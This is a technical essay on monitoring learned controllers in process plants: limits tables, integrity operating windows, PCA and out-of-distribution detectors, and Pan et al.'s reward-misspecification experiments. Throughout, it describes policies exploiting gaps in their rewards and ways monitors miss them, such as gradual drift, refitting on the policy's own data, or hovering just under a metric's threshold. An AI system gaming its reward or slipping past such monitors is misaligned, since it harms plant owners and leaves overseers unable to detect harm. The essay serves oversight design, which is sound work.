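Most plants have an operating envelope, a set of written limits that their engineers drew up long before anyone proposed a learned controller. Different departments usually maintain these limits in separate tables, and the controller's listed constraints may include only a fraction of them. A monitor that checks plant data against all the tables can therefore catch some harm that the constraint filter misses.

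### Operating limits, safe limits and alarms

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and to evaluate what happens outside those limits.

Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes how a limits table typically works. A process might have operating limits of 100 and 120 °C. If the temperature leaves that range, operators or the control system act to bring it back. The plant risks damaged equipment, injuries or a release if the temperature passes the safe limit, which lies further out. The gap between the operating and safe limits gives people time to respond, though sometimes very little. As the temperature nears the safe limit, the response changes from troubleshooting to shutting the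 process down.

Alarm limits don't always match either kind of limit, because engineers choose many alarm settings for product quality or ease of operation. Companies also use the term "safe operating limit" in different ways. An assessor should ask which limit a number represents and what happens beyond it.

### Integrity operating windows

These limits mainly guard against events that unfold in minutes or hours. Corrosion can take years, and refineries and chemical plants manage it with integrity operating windows. A window is a range for a process variable that affects how fast equipment deteriorates, such as temperature or acidity. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance is *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), which engineers usually call RP 584.

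Davis, in *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*, explains how specialists write such a program. They start with the ways a piece of equipment could fail, such as a particular type of corrosion, and work back to the process conditions that drive each one. They then set limits on those conditions, rank the limits by risk and decide who must respond.

RP 584 has three levels. The time scales below come from *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (Caserta, 2020), and the examples come from an article published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020).

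| Level | Time for damage to develop outside the limit | Example from a refinery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic conditions at the top of a crude distillation column | An alarm sounds and the operator corrects the condition at once |
| Standard | Weeks to months, or the interval between major shutdowns | Extra sulfur in the feed, which speeds up corrosion above 500 °F (260 °C) | Operators and a specialist receive an alert and correct the condition within a set time |
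| Informational | Long term | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to salts that pit the metal | Specialists follow the trend and may change the inspection schedule |

Sites use these labels differently. In AFPM's *Question 21*, a 2017 discussion organised by a refiners' trade association, a consultant said that some refineries expect an immediate response when a critical window is breached, while others allow 24 to 48 hours.

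An operator who sees a high temperature would normally lower the setpoint, but a learned policy that controls the setpoint may raise it again five minutes later. The written response for each critical window should therefore state when the operator should switch the plant to the fallback controller.

### What a window adds to a constraint filter

Windows can cover variables that the controller's designers never considered. One example from the AFPM discussion is a unit that treats heavy oil with hydrogen. At about 450 °F (232 °C), naphthenic acids in its feed can start to corrode the equipment.

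Suppose a policy on this unit is rewarded for saving furnace fuel, and its listed constraints cover only reactor temperature and pressure. It could save fuel by using more heat from the reactor's hot product to warm the feed before the furnace. The feed might then exceed 450 °F in pipes that used to run cooler. The filter would allow this, but a monitor using the plant's corrosion windows would flag it.

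Engineers could copy that temperature limit into the filter, and they should do the same for most critical windows. Other windows are harder to copy. A standard window may allow a week for a response, well beyond many filters' prediction horizons. Some variables have no online sensor, and AIChE describes windows that rely on weekly laboratory samples. A policy that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions between samples, and the filter has no new measurement to check them against. A monitor can still catch a departure from the window when the next result arrives.

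AIChE also reports that some refiners take at least 12 samples to establish a variable's normal level. They should repeat the sampling after a learned policy takes over, because the old baseline was measured under the previous controller.

### Limits that nobody wrote or enforced

Windows share the filter's main weakness, which is that someone has to write them. API states that RP 584 is not intended to list every window or every variable that might need one. Chemical Processing reports that audits may find a significant number of relevant variables missing from a plant's limits tables, often because the people who wrote the tables never compared them with the hazard analysis. That comparison is a good check, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from both documents.

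Integrity windows are also narrow, since Caserta defines them as limits on conditions that affect fixed equipment and piping. They don't normally cover pump wear, greenhouse gases, product quality or the load on the next unit. They also tend to limit a variable's value rather than how much it changes, so a corrosion window would probably not have flagged the oxygen setpoints that swung between extremes in the wastewater benchmark.

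Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, observes that sites often define integrity operating windows (IOWs) without fully managing them, or let the programme lapse. Staff also need a working alarm to tell them when a limit is passed. In November 2023, heater tubes overheated and ruptured at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2025), the design allowed normal operation up to 780 °F and set 1,120 °F as the highest temperature at which the tubes could withstand the process pressure. Chemical Engineering's *CSB issues final investigation report on 2023 Marathon plant fire* reports that the plant had no effective alarm to warn staff when the tubes passed safe limits.

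### Measuring time near a limit

A policy can cause harm without leaving the envelope. Caserta writes that damage within the windows should be predictable, but that "this does not necessarily mean low rates of damage". The prediction depends on how the plant usually runs. If a policy keeps the plant mostly at the edge of a window, where the incumbent controller rarely operated, the inspection schedule may be wrong even though every reading is acceptable.

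Suppose a temperature has a limit of 90 °C, and under the incumbent controller it was above 88 °C for 1% of hours. The policy keeps it above 88 °C for 70% of hours but never lets it exceed 90 °C, so the filter blocks nothing and no alarm sounds. Routine reports may not show the change either. AIChE recommends reporting critical and standard windows only when a variable crosses a limit, and reviewing all windows at least once a quarter, so three months could pass before anyone noticed.

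A simple measure would show the change within days. For an upper limit $L$ and a band of width $\delta$ below it, the time near the limit is

$$T_\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[L-\delta<y_i\le L\right]$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are hourly readings and the bracket counts 1 for a reading inside the band and 0 for any other. With $L=90$ and $\delta=2$, $T_\delta$ rises from 0.01 to 0.70, or from less than two hours a week to about 118. Similar measures are already in use. A guide from the automation company Emerson, for example, covers tracking how often a process approaches its quality limits.

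A 70-fold rise in $T_\delta$ may cause much less than 70 times the damage, depending on how damage varies with temperature. Suppose the temperature is 89 °C inside the band and 84 °C the rest of the time, and a seal ages twice as fast for every 10 °C rise. The seal would then age about 28% faster under the policy. But if damage occurs at a constant rate above 88 °C and not at all below it, the damage would be 70 times as great. Someone who knows the equipment has to judge which description is closer.

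The width of the band also matters, because a policy that holds the temperature at 87.9 °C spends no time above 88 °C and so scores zero. Engineers should calculate the measure for several widths. They should also keep it out of the reward, since a policy penalised for time above 88 °C may learn to hold the temperature just below that.

The baseline should show how the hours near the limit were distributed over the year. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, which could all have fallen in a single hot week. $T_\delta$ for that week would have been 52%, so one week at 70% under the policy might not be very unusual, but four such weeks in a row would be.

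### When the profit is at the limit

Running close to a limit is often what the owner paid for. Much of the financial benefit of conventional advanced process control comes from reducing fluctuations so that engineers can move the average closer to the limit.

The 70% in the example could come from the same kind of improvement. Suppose the temperature under the incumbent controller followed a bell curve with an average of 84.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. About 1% of readings would be above 88 °C, and about one in 8,000 would be above 90 °C, which is roughly one hour a year. If the policy cuts the standard deviation to 0.48 °C, it can raise the average to 88.25 °C with almost the same chance of exceeding 90 °C. The temperature would then be above 88 °C 70% of the time.

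The measure alone can't distinguish this improvement from harm. The most profitable operating point is usually at one or more limits, so $T_\delta$ will probably flag any competent policy in its first few weeks. An alert should therefore start a review rather than switch off the policy.

The reviewer should ask whoever set the limit whether the plant could run at 89 °C permanently. If a liquid boils at 90 °C and nothing deteriorates gradually below that temperature, the answer may well be yes, and engineers can record the new pattern as normal. If that person assumed the plant would reach high temperatures only briefly, engineers can lower the limit or cap the monthly hours above 88 °C. Even if they accept the new pattern, they may still need to inspect the equipment more often.

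These alerts should go to engineers. The consultant in the AFPM discussion said that operators tend to see informational alarms as a nuisance and that engineers can follow them better with their own tools. Alerts about time spent near a limit should also go to engineers, since they rarely call for action within a shift.

### Corrosion at the Richmond refinery

Slow changes in operating conditions have contributed to real failures. Inspectioneering Journal (2017) describes many incident investigations in which such drift had increased the damage to equipment. In one well-documented case, which did not involve a learned controller, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012.

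The pipe carried hot oil from a crude distillation column. When it ruptured, the escaping vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 survived. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment over the following weeks. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) attributes the rupture to sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds react with hot steel and thin it. More sulfur and higher temperatures speed up the reaction.

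The sulfur content of the Richmond refinery's crude oil rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, but the blended feed stayed below the unit's design limit for sulfur. The temperature of the oil entering the line rose from 625 °F in 1992 to 680 °F in 2002. In 1991 the refinery shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most corrosive of the sulfur compounds, from this stream. Chevron did not formally review how the extra sulfur or the loss of this equipment would affect corrosion in the pipe.

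The pipe section that burst lost about 33% of its wall thickness in its first 26 years and another 57% in the next ten, more than four times the earlier rate. CSB notes that refiners increasingly buy high-sulfur crudes because they are cheaper. A reward for running such a unit would almost certainly include the cost of crude but could easily omit pipe thickness.

The refinery's inspectors regularly measured the line's wall thickness at 19 places, but none was on the section that burst, according to CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). Most of the data came from elbows and other fittings, whose steel generally contained more silicon and corroded more slowly. These data indicated that the line could run safely until 2016. An inspector had checked the section in 2002 and found about a third of the wall gone. The result went into a note but not into the part of the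 database that tracked corrosion, and nobody inspected the section again.

A corrosion window on the line's temperature or sulfur content might have helped by prompting specialists to recalculate the corrosion rate. RP 584, which covers such windows, first appeared in 2014, although some companies used similar limits earlier. Tracking time near the limit might have missed the increase in sulfur, because an 85% rise can still end well below a design limit. A comparison with the plant's own history would have shown the increase. But neither method would have revealed that this section of the line contained almost no silicon.

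More warnings might not have changed the outcome. In 2002 an employee noticed the higher temperature and recommended more inspections. Over ten years, staff made at least six recommendations to inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with more resistant steel, but the CSB found that management did not implement them. Someone with the authority to restrict or stop a learned policy therefore needs to be responsible for each alert.

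The refinery's hazard analysis did not list corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in this line. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) explains that Chevron's hazard reviews identified such mechanisms only if a participant happened to know about them. The board had urged the company to hold separate reviews of how equipment deteriorates, and it accepted Chevron's response in 2017. Plants should hold a similar review before a learned controller starts up, and again whenever engineers widen its permitted range. The temperature at Richmond rose 55 °F over ten years, but a policy with enough freedom could make the same change within days.

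## Monitors based on historical plant data

Engineers fit a history monitor to data from a period when the plant ran normally, and it raises an alarm when current data look different. This automates the kind of comparison that would have revealed the rise in sulfur at Richmond. Nobody has to write a limit for each variable or name the objective that the reward omits, so a history monitor could in principle catch harm that nobody anticipated. Whether it does depends on what the sensors record and which data the engineers count as normal.

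### Fitting a model of normal operation

The simplest monitor based on historical data charts each variable against its own normal range, but it misses changes in how the variables move together. Multivariate statistical process monitoring checks the variables jointly. The standard version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which researchers began applying to process plants in the early 1990s, according to the review *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* (2025).

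An engineer starts with $n$ readings of $m$ variables from normal operation and standardises each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the standardised readings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In a heating network, the first direction might correspond to cold weather, when heat demand, gas use and water flow all rise together. Each direction is a unit vector $p_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the standardised readings along it. The engineer keeps the first $k$ directions, which contain most of the variation, and treats the rest as mainly noise.

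The monitor then calculates two numbers for each new reading $x$:

$$T^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(p_i^{\top}x)^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad \text{SPE}=\sum_{i=k+1}^{m}(p_i^{\top}x)^2$$

The first, Hotelling's $T^2$, measures how far the plant is from its average within the usual pattern, scaled by how much the plant normally varies in each direction. It rises when heat demand is exceptionally high and gas use is high to match. The second, the squared prediction error (SPE), measures how far the plant departs from that pattern. It rises when gas use is high but heat demand isn't.

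Each number needs an alarm limit. If the readings follow a multivariate normal distribution, the limit for $T^2$ can come from a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, as in *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022). For two directions, the 99% limit is 9.2. With few readings, the estimated variances are themselves uncertain and the limit has to be higher. *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring* (2024) uses

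$$T^2_{\text{limit}}=\frac{k(n-1)(n+1)}{n(n-k)}\,F(k,\,n-k)$$

where $F(k,n-k)$ is the chosen percentile of the F-distribution. For two directions and a 99% limit, this gives 13.3 with 20 readings and 9.9 with 100, and it approaches 9.2 as the data accumulate.

Plant data often don't follow a normal distribution, so many engineers instead use the data to set each limit at the value that 99% of readings from normal operation stay below. In *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, Zhang (2026) sets the limits this way using a smoothed estimate of the distribution, and raises an alarm if either number exceeds its limit. Even a perfectly set 99% limit produces about three false alarms a day on each chart if readings arrive every five minutes.

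### Three policies within the same limits

Suppose a policy sets the feed rate and the steam flow of a distillation column. More feed usually needs more steam, and the two have a historical correlation of 0.9. The constraint filter allows each to vary within 3 standard deviations of its average. Policy A holds both at 1.5 standard deviations above average. Policy B holds the feed at +1.5 and the steam at −1.5. Policy C alternates between setting both to +1 and both to −1, much like the oxygen setpoints that swung between extremes in the wastewater benchmark. The filter passes all three policies because each variable stays within its own limits.

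PCA finds two directions here. One is the sum of the two variables, with a variance of 1.9, and the other is their difference, with a variance of 0.1. If the engineer keeps both,

$$T^2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{3.8}+\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{0.2}$$

Policies A, B and C have $T^2$ values of 2.4, 45 and 1.1, so only B exceeds the limit of 9.2 and raises an alarm. B's feed and steam are each as far from average as A's, but historically they have almost never moved that far in opposite directions. A monitor needs both charts because B's $T^2$ falls to zero if the engineer keeps only the first direction, while its SPE rises to 4.5, above the limit of about 0.7.

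Policy A is easy to miss because any single reading of (+1.5, +1.5) is unremarkable, but it is odd for the plant to stay there. The average of 20 independent readings normally varies much less than one reading does, so the same deviation in the average gives a $T^2$ 20 times as large, which is 47 for policy A. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) notes that the ordinary $T^2$ chart is insensitive to small shifts and describes two standard remedies that work on a similar principle. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart averages readings, giving recent ones more weight, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to notice.

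Policy C looks normal when its readings are averaged, because they cancel to zero. The engineer needs a measure of movement, such as how often the feed crosses its average. If readings were independent, the feed would cross its average at all 19 consecutive steps by chance about once in 500,000 attempts.

However, plant readings taken minutes apart are rarely independent. They are usually autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles the one before. Suppose each variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous reading, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on. Twenty readings then give as much information about the average as 1.8 independent ones, and policy A's average scores only 4.3. An engineer would need 63 readings to flag the policy, compared with four if they were independent. At five-minute intervals, collecting 63 readings takes only a little over five hours. The delay becomes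 serious when normal conditions persist for weeks, as they may with a seasonal feedstock.

Ignoring the autocorrelation causes the opposite problem. If the engineer treats those 20 readings as independent, about two-thirds of normal batches will exceed the limit, instead of 1%.

The usual remedy, which the same review mentions, is to forecast each reading from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. This works very well for policy C, which keeps jumping when the forecast is for no change. But policies A and B hold still, so the forecasts soon match their readings and the errors become small.

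| Policy | $T^2$ of one reading | Average of 20 independent readings | Average of 20 autocorrelated readings | One forecast error after the policy settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both high | 2.4 | 47 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| B, feed high and steam low | 45 | 900 | 81 | 2.4 |
| C, alternating | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The limit is 9.2 in every column. No single column flags all three policies, so an assessor who hears that a plant has PCA monitoring should ask what it charts.

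### Detection on the Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers usually test these monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant that Eastman Chemical engineers published in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 11 adjustable quantities such as valve positions. In the most common version, each test lasts 48 hours, with a reading every three minutes, and one of 21 faults begins after eight hours. The detection rate is the share of readings after the fault begins that raise an alarm.

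Monitors catch many of the faults almost perfectly, but they mostly miss faults 3, 9 and 15. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) compares eight variants of PCA and finds that none reliably detects those three. Zhang's monitor is a neural network that learns which variables influence which others. Its average detection rate of 82% was the highest of the eight methods in that study, but it did little better on the three hard faults. The table compares it with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that allows for curved patterns.

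| Fault | Kernel PCA ($T^2$), detection rate | Zhang's network, detection rate | Zhang's network, false alarms before the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: step in the temperature of one feed | 3.5% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| 9: random variation in the same temperature | 3.9% | 16.8% | 5.1% |
| 13: slow drift in the reaction rate | 95.5% | 95.8% | 4.5% |
| 14: sticking valve, reactor cooling water | 99.99% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
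| 15: sticking valve, condenser cooling water | 6.6% | 21.9% | 4.5% |

False alarms affect how to interpret these figures. For fault 3, the network raised alarms on 12.9% of readings before the fault and 17.9% after it. The highest detection rate for fault 9 among the eight PCA variants was 5.8%, and that variant raised alarms on 8.8% of normal readings.

A more recent test had a similar result. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 400 fault-free runs and measured how often it ranked a faulty period as more abnormal than a normal one. The network scored 0.500, 0.537 and 0.519 on faults 3, 9 and 15, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and averaged 0.816 on the others.

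Their network also did worse on most faults that shift a variable to a new steady level than on random variation, possibly because it subtracts each variable's average within every window of 50 readings, which would hide much of a steady shift. A monitor built this way might miss policy A too.

*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) cites earlier findings that the three hard-to-detect faults cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. The plant's control loops probably explain much of this. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a class of faults that disturb the plant at first, then become harder to see in the data as the control system compensates. A feedback loop that holds the measured temperature at its setpoint leaves little deviation for a monitor to detect.

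Faults 14 and 15 are especially relevant to equipment wear because both are sticking cooling-water valves, a common result of wear. Monitors detect one almost every time and the other hardly ever. Engineers therefore can't assume that a monitor that detects when a policy is wearing out one valve will also detect it at another.

*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that PCA combined with cumulative sums can detect all three hard faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin. This delay is a serious drawback for an operator who has minutes to respond. It matters less for an omitted objective such as pump wear, where an alarm after several days may still be early enough.

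Sudden equipment failures are much easier to detect. In tests for *OperAItor* (2026), which uses AI agents to help run chemical processes, a PCA monitor confirmed a tripped pump, a loss of condenser cooling and a faulty pressure sensor within one to two minutes. The variables that contributed most to each alarm also matched the affected equipment.

Large plants are also harder to monitor because normal variation in other units can hide a change in one. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman simulator together and put each fault into only one copy. PCA detected none of the faults, although methods that allow for curved patterns did better. The number of variables alone can hide a change. With 50 independent variables, the 99% limit for $T^2$ is about 76 and normal readings average 50. If one variable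 moves to 5 standard deviations above its average, the expected $T^2$ rises only to 74, so most readings still raise no alarm. Monitoring each unit separately partly avoids this problem.

Some neural networks score far higher on this benchmark. *A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes* (Pal, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes existing fault-diagnosis networks as close to saturation, with little room for improvement. But these classifiers usually learn from labelled examples of each fault, and nobody has labelled examples of a harm they haven't thought of. The lower scores of monitors trained only on normal data are therefore a better guide to how well a monitor would catch such a harm.

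It is uncertain how well these results apply to working plants. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) argues that simulators lack the noise, operational complexity and irregular faults of real plants, so it tests monitors on data from a pilot-scale distillation column. *NoBOOM* provides data from real chemical processes, including one that BASF runs. *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* reports that a monitor on one company's catalytic reformer saved about $12.4 million a year, but also finds that no published account of an industrial application includes enough detail or data for others to check its results. The benchmark's faults also come from outside the controller, so they show how well a monitor detects a disturbance or a broken valve, which may differ from how well it detects a learned policy exploiting a gap in the controller's reward.

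### Detecting unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed related monitors under the name "out-of-distribution detection". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the aim as identifying unfamiliar situations, for example with software that checks whether observed behaviour is consistent with learned behaviour. A policy may act badly in conditions absent from its training, so an alarm can be a reason to switch to the fallback controller.

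In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight such detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They trained one policy, kept it fixed and fitted the detectors to 30 of its normal runs. They then introduced nine kinds of disturbance, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft responds. They used the same kind of score as Ammar Khodja and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance level.

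A detector with essentially the same formula as $T^2$ averaged 0.649. Another, which summarised each recent stretch of data by statistics such as its average, slope and range, reached 0.839, consistent with the lesson of policies A and C. The best detector reached 0.874. It used several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, so it could detect a wrong response to an action even when the resulting state looked ordinary.

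The best detector was also one of the slowest. It raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the disturbance, out of a possible 334, because Mittag and colleagues had set its alarm limit at the highest score in the normal validation data. The detector that used summary statistics took 49 steps. Small disturbances were also harder to detect. For one disturbance, the best detector's score fell from 0.927 at a severity of 0.8 to 0.608 at 0.1.

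The best detector scored only 0.636 when the craft responded differently to just one of its four actions. A plant equivalent might be a pump that loses performance only at high speed. Most of the monitor's data would look ordinary, because the fault would show only when the policy ran the pump at high speed.

Their study also shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. One detector's output drifts naturally as a run proceeds, so it appeared to distinguish the later part of undisturbed runs from the earlier part, with a score of 0.812. Mittag and colleagues corrected for this by comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same time steps, which lowered that detector's average across the nine disturbances from 0.901 to 0.539. Plant engineers can similarly mistake a seasonal change for an effect of a new policy if they compare the policy's first winter with the old controller's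 summer.

Simple statistics may be enough for many purposes. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average over each run and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Its detector matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests, and was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate with roughly 600 times less computation.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a detector that learns how the environment normally moves from one state to the next. It uses conformal prediction, a method of setting limits from data with a known error rate, to give a statistical guarantee on the share of unfamiliar cases it catches. The guarantee covers only cases that differ from the training data, and the owner could also object to a familiar state.

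The choice of reference data is therefore critical. Suppose a policy has learned in a simulator to hold a reactor at its upper temperature bound, which ages the catalyst. A detector fitted to that policy's training data, or to its own runs as in *OOD-RL-Bench*, treats the upper bound as normal. It raises no alarm while the catalyst ages and may raise one when the policy lowers the temperature. To detect a change in how the plant runs, engineers have to fit the monitor to data from the incumbent controller. They may also want a detector fitted to the policy's data, since it can show when the policy faces unfamiliar conditions. Some detectors compare whole policies rather than individual states.

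### Novelty and harm

Policy B feeds the column more than usual and uses less steam. Its $T^2$ of 45 could reflect a saving the owner wanted, if the policy has found a way to recover more heat, or damage, if the product is now less pure. Neither $T^2$ nor the SPE contains a term for what the owner values, so no alarm limit can separate the two cases.

Some alarms will also occur only because the controller has changed. The correlation between feed and steam comes partly from physics, but it may also come from an old rule that raised the steam whenever the feed rose. A new policy that follows a different rule will break the correlation on its first day. Any learned controller worth installing will probably break some correlation like this, so a burst of alarms is likely at start-up.

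One response is to monitor only relationships that should hold under any controller, such as a heat balance. Zhang's network is similarly designed to identify links that stay stable while other correlations change, on the theory that the stable links are causal. This requires data from sufficiently varied operation, and Zhang adds expert knowledge of the process where the data lack variety. Without such knowledge, a network may learn the wrong links. When Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared their network's 50 strongest links with 22 known physical relationships, only two matched, while ordinary correlation found seven. An engineer should therefore treat a network's explanation of an alarm as a lead to check.

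The reverse error is missing harm that was already present in the historical data. If the old controller was wearing out a pump, the monitor has learned that wear as part of normal operation. Similarly, a monitor trained on historical data from the Danish wastewater works would accept a new policy that emitted as much nitrous oxide as the old rules did.

A monitor can also miss an omitted objective because no sensor measures it or anything that moves with it. At the Danish works, readings of ammonium and the air supply might have revealed a rise in nitrous oxide. Without those readings, $T^2$ and the SPE would have stayed the same however much gas escaped. Even a good substitute measurement can fail under a new policy. For example, vibration may always have risen with bearing wear at the old pump speeds, but nobody knows whether it still does at speeds that the old controller never used.

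Engineers can therefore take the list of omitted objectives they drew up before start-up and note which measured variables would show whether each one is being met. The monitor cannot protect an objective that has no such variables.

### Drift and limited variety in the data

Normal operation changes as feedstocks vary and catalysts age, so a monitor fitted two years ago may raise alarms constantly, and operators will learn to ignore it. Fitting one model to every condition the plant has operated under reduces the alarms. But as Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain, the region that counts as normal then becomes so large that moderate faults fall inside it, and the monitor detects gradual faults such as catalyst deactivation only after they are well advanced.

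They propose a separate, tighter region for each operating condition, with permitted paths between them, but have not yet tested this part of their design. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) describes a form of PCA that learns new operating modes while retaining what it learned about earlier ones. Either approach could suit a plant that alternates between products. But someone still has to decide whether the pattern that appears after a learned policy takes over is a legitimate new mode, which the monitor was supposed to help determine.

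Historical data can also vary too little. Existing controllers often hold some settings almost constant, as the old rules did in the cooling trials. Suppose a water temperature has had a standard deviation of 0.1 °C over a year, and a new policy raises it by 1 °C. Even if this change is harmless, it amounts to 10 standard deviations and adds at least 100 to a $T^2$ that uses every direction.

If a variable barely changed in the historical data, it is better to give it a minimum standard deviation, based on what matters physically, than to remove it from the monitor. With a minimum of 0.5 °C, a 1 °C change counts as 2 standard deviations and no longer dominates the score. Removing the variable, whether because it causes alarms or because it carried so little information in the old data, would make the monitor ignore a setting that the new policy has just started to use.

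### Refitting the monitor on the new policy's data

When a monitor raises alarms for weeks after start-up and nobody finds a fault, refitting it on recent data is the natural response. In the two-variable example, suppose engineers combine the old data with data from policy B, and let $q$ be the fraction that comes from B. Its score then falls from 45 to

$$T^2_B=\frac{4.5\,(1-q)}{0.1+4.5\,q}$$

About a month of policy B in a year of data ($q=0.08$) is enough to stop the alarm, because the score falls to 9.0, just below the limit. If half the data come from policy B, policy B scores 1.0 and looks more normal than a typical reading did before.

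The refit also makes the monitor worse at detecting other faults. With half the data from policy B, the correlation between feed and steam falls from 0.9 to about −0.1, so the monitor's model no longer has them rising together. A reading of (−1, +1), with low feed and high steam, would have scored 20 against the old data but now scores 5.2 and raises no alarm.

Some monitors update themselves. One method in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* keeps a moving window of data. If a new reading raises no alarm but contains new information about the process, the method adds it to the window and drops the oldest one. This rule would exclude policy B's readings, which raise alarms from the start, but it does not exclude readings from a policy that changes the plant gradually.

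Suppose a policy raises a temperature by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the monitor refits every four weeks on the previous four weeks of data. The temperature is never more than 0.6 standard deviations above the monitor's latest average, so the monitor is unlikely to flag it. After a year, the temperature is 5.2 standard deviations above where it started. Sulfur at Richmond increased even more slowly, by an average of about 2.2% a year, and a monitor refitted annually would probably have accepted each year's increase.

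Refitting is still necessary, because a monitor that never adapts eventually becomes useless for catching sudden faults. Engineers can keep two versions. The adaptive version warns operators about broken pumps and faulty sensors. Engineers fit the frozen version once, to the incumbent controller's data, and use it in a monthly report that shows how far the plant has moved from its old operation and in which variables. If they accept a change as normal, they should record who approved it and on what evidence, and leave the frozen version as it is.

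## Using past operation as a reference for the new policy

A frozen monitor shows how far a new policy has moved the plant from its old operation. This matters because the plant's operators often acted on concerns that nobody wrote down. An operator who has heard a pump cavitate keeps its inlet pressure up, and one who has had complaints from the next unit's operators changes the feed slowly. These precautions may be missing from the reward and the listed constraints, but they show up in the plant's data.

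Engineers can use those traces to check the new policy's actions against a controller they trust, to penalise the policy during training for departing from past behaviour, or to infer the hidden limits from what operators avoided. Each use assumes that the operators had good reasons for what they did.

### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test of the comparison. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in highway traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing a video game. Some rewards gave a concern too little weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction. The researchers trained neural networks of increasing size on each reward and scored the networks on the true objective.

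With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the change was sudden. One traffic reward used average speed instead of average journey time. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the highway kept their speed while the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. The epidemic reward that left out political cost is the closest to the case of a missing objective. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many infections. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been politically costly.

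Longer training, finer control of the actions and better sensors also lowered the true score in some tasks. Plant operators who retrain a policy with a larger network, or give it more sensors, should therefore repeat any comparison they ran on the earlier version.

To see whether software could catch the bad policies without knowing the true objective, Pan and colleagues gave it a trusted policy, a fairly small network with acceptable performance. At regular intervals, the detector takes the state that the unknown policy has reached and compares the two policies' action probabilities there. One of the measures is the Hellinger distance,

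$$H=\frac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities that the unknown and trusted policies choose action $a$. It is 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy raises a setpoint with probability 0.9 and otherwise holds it, and the unknown policy raises it with probability 0.5, the distance is 0.11. The detector then scores the whole run by the average distance or by its range, the gap between the largest and smallest values.

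The table gives the chance that each detector ranks a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Flawed reward | Policies tested (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
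| Highway merge, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

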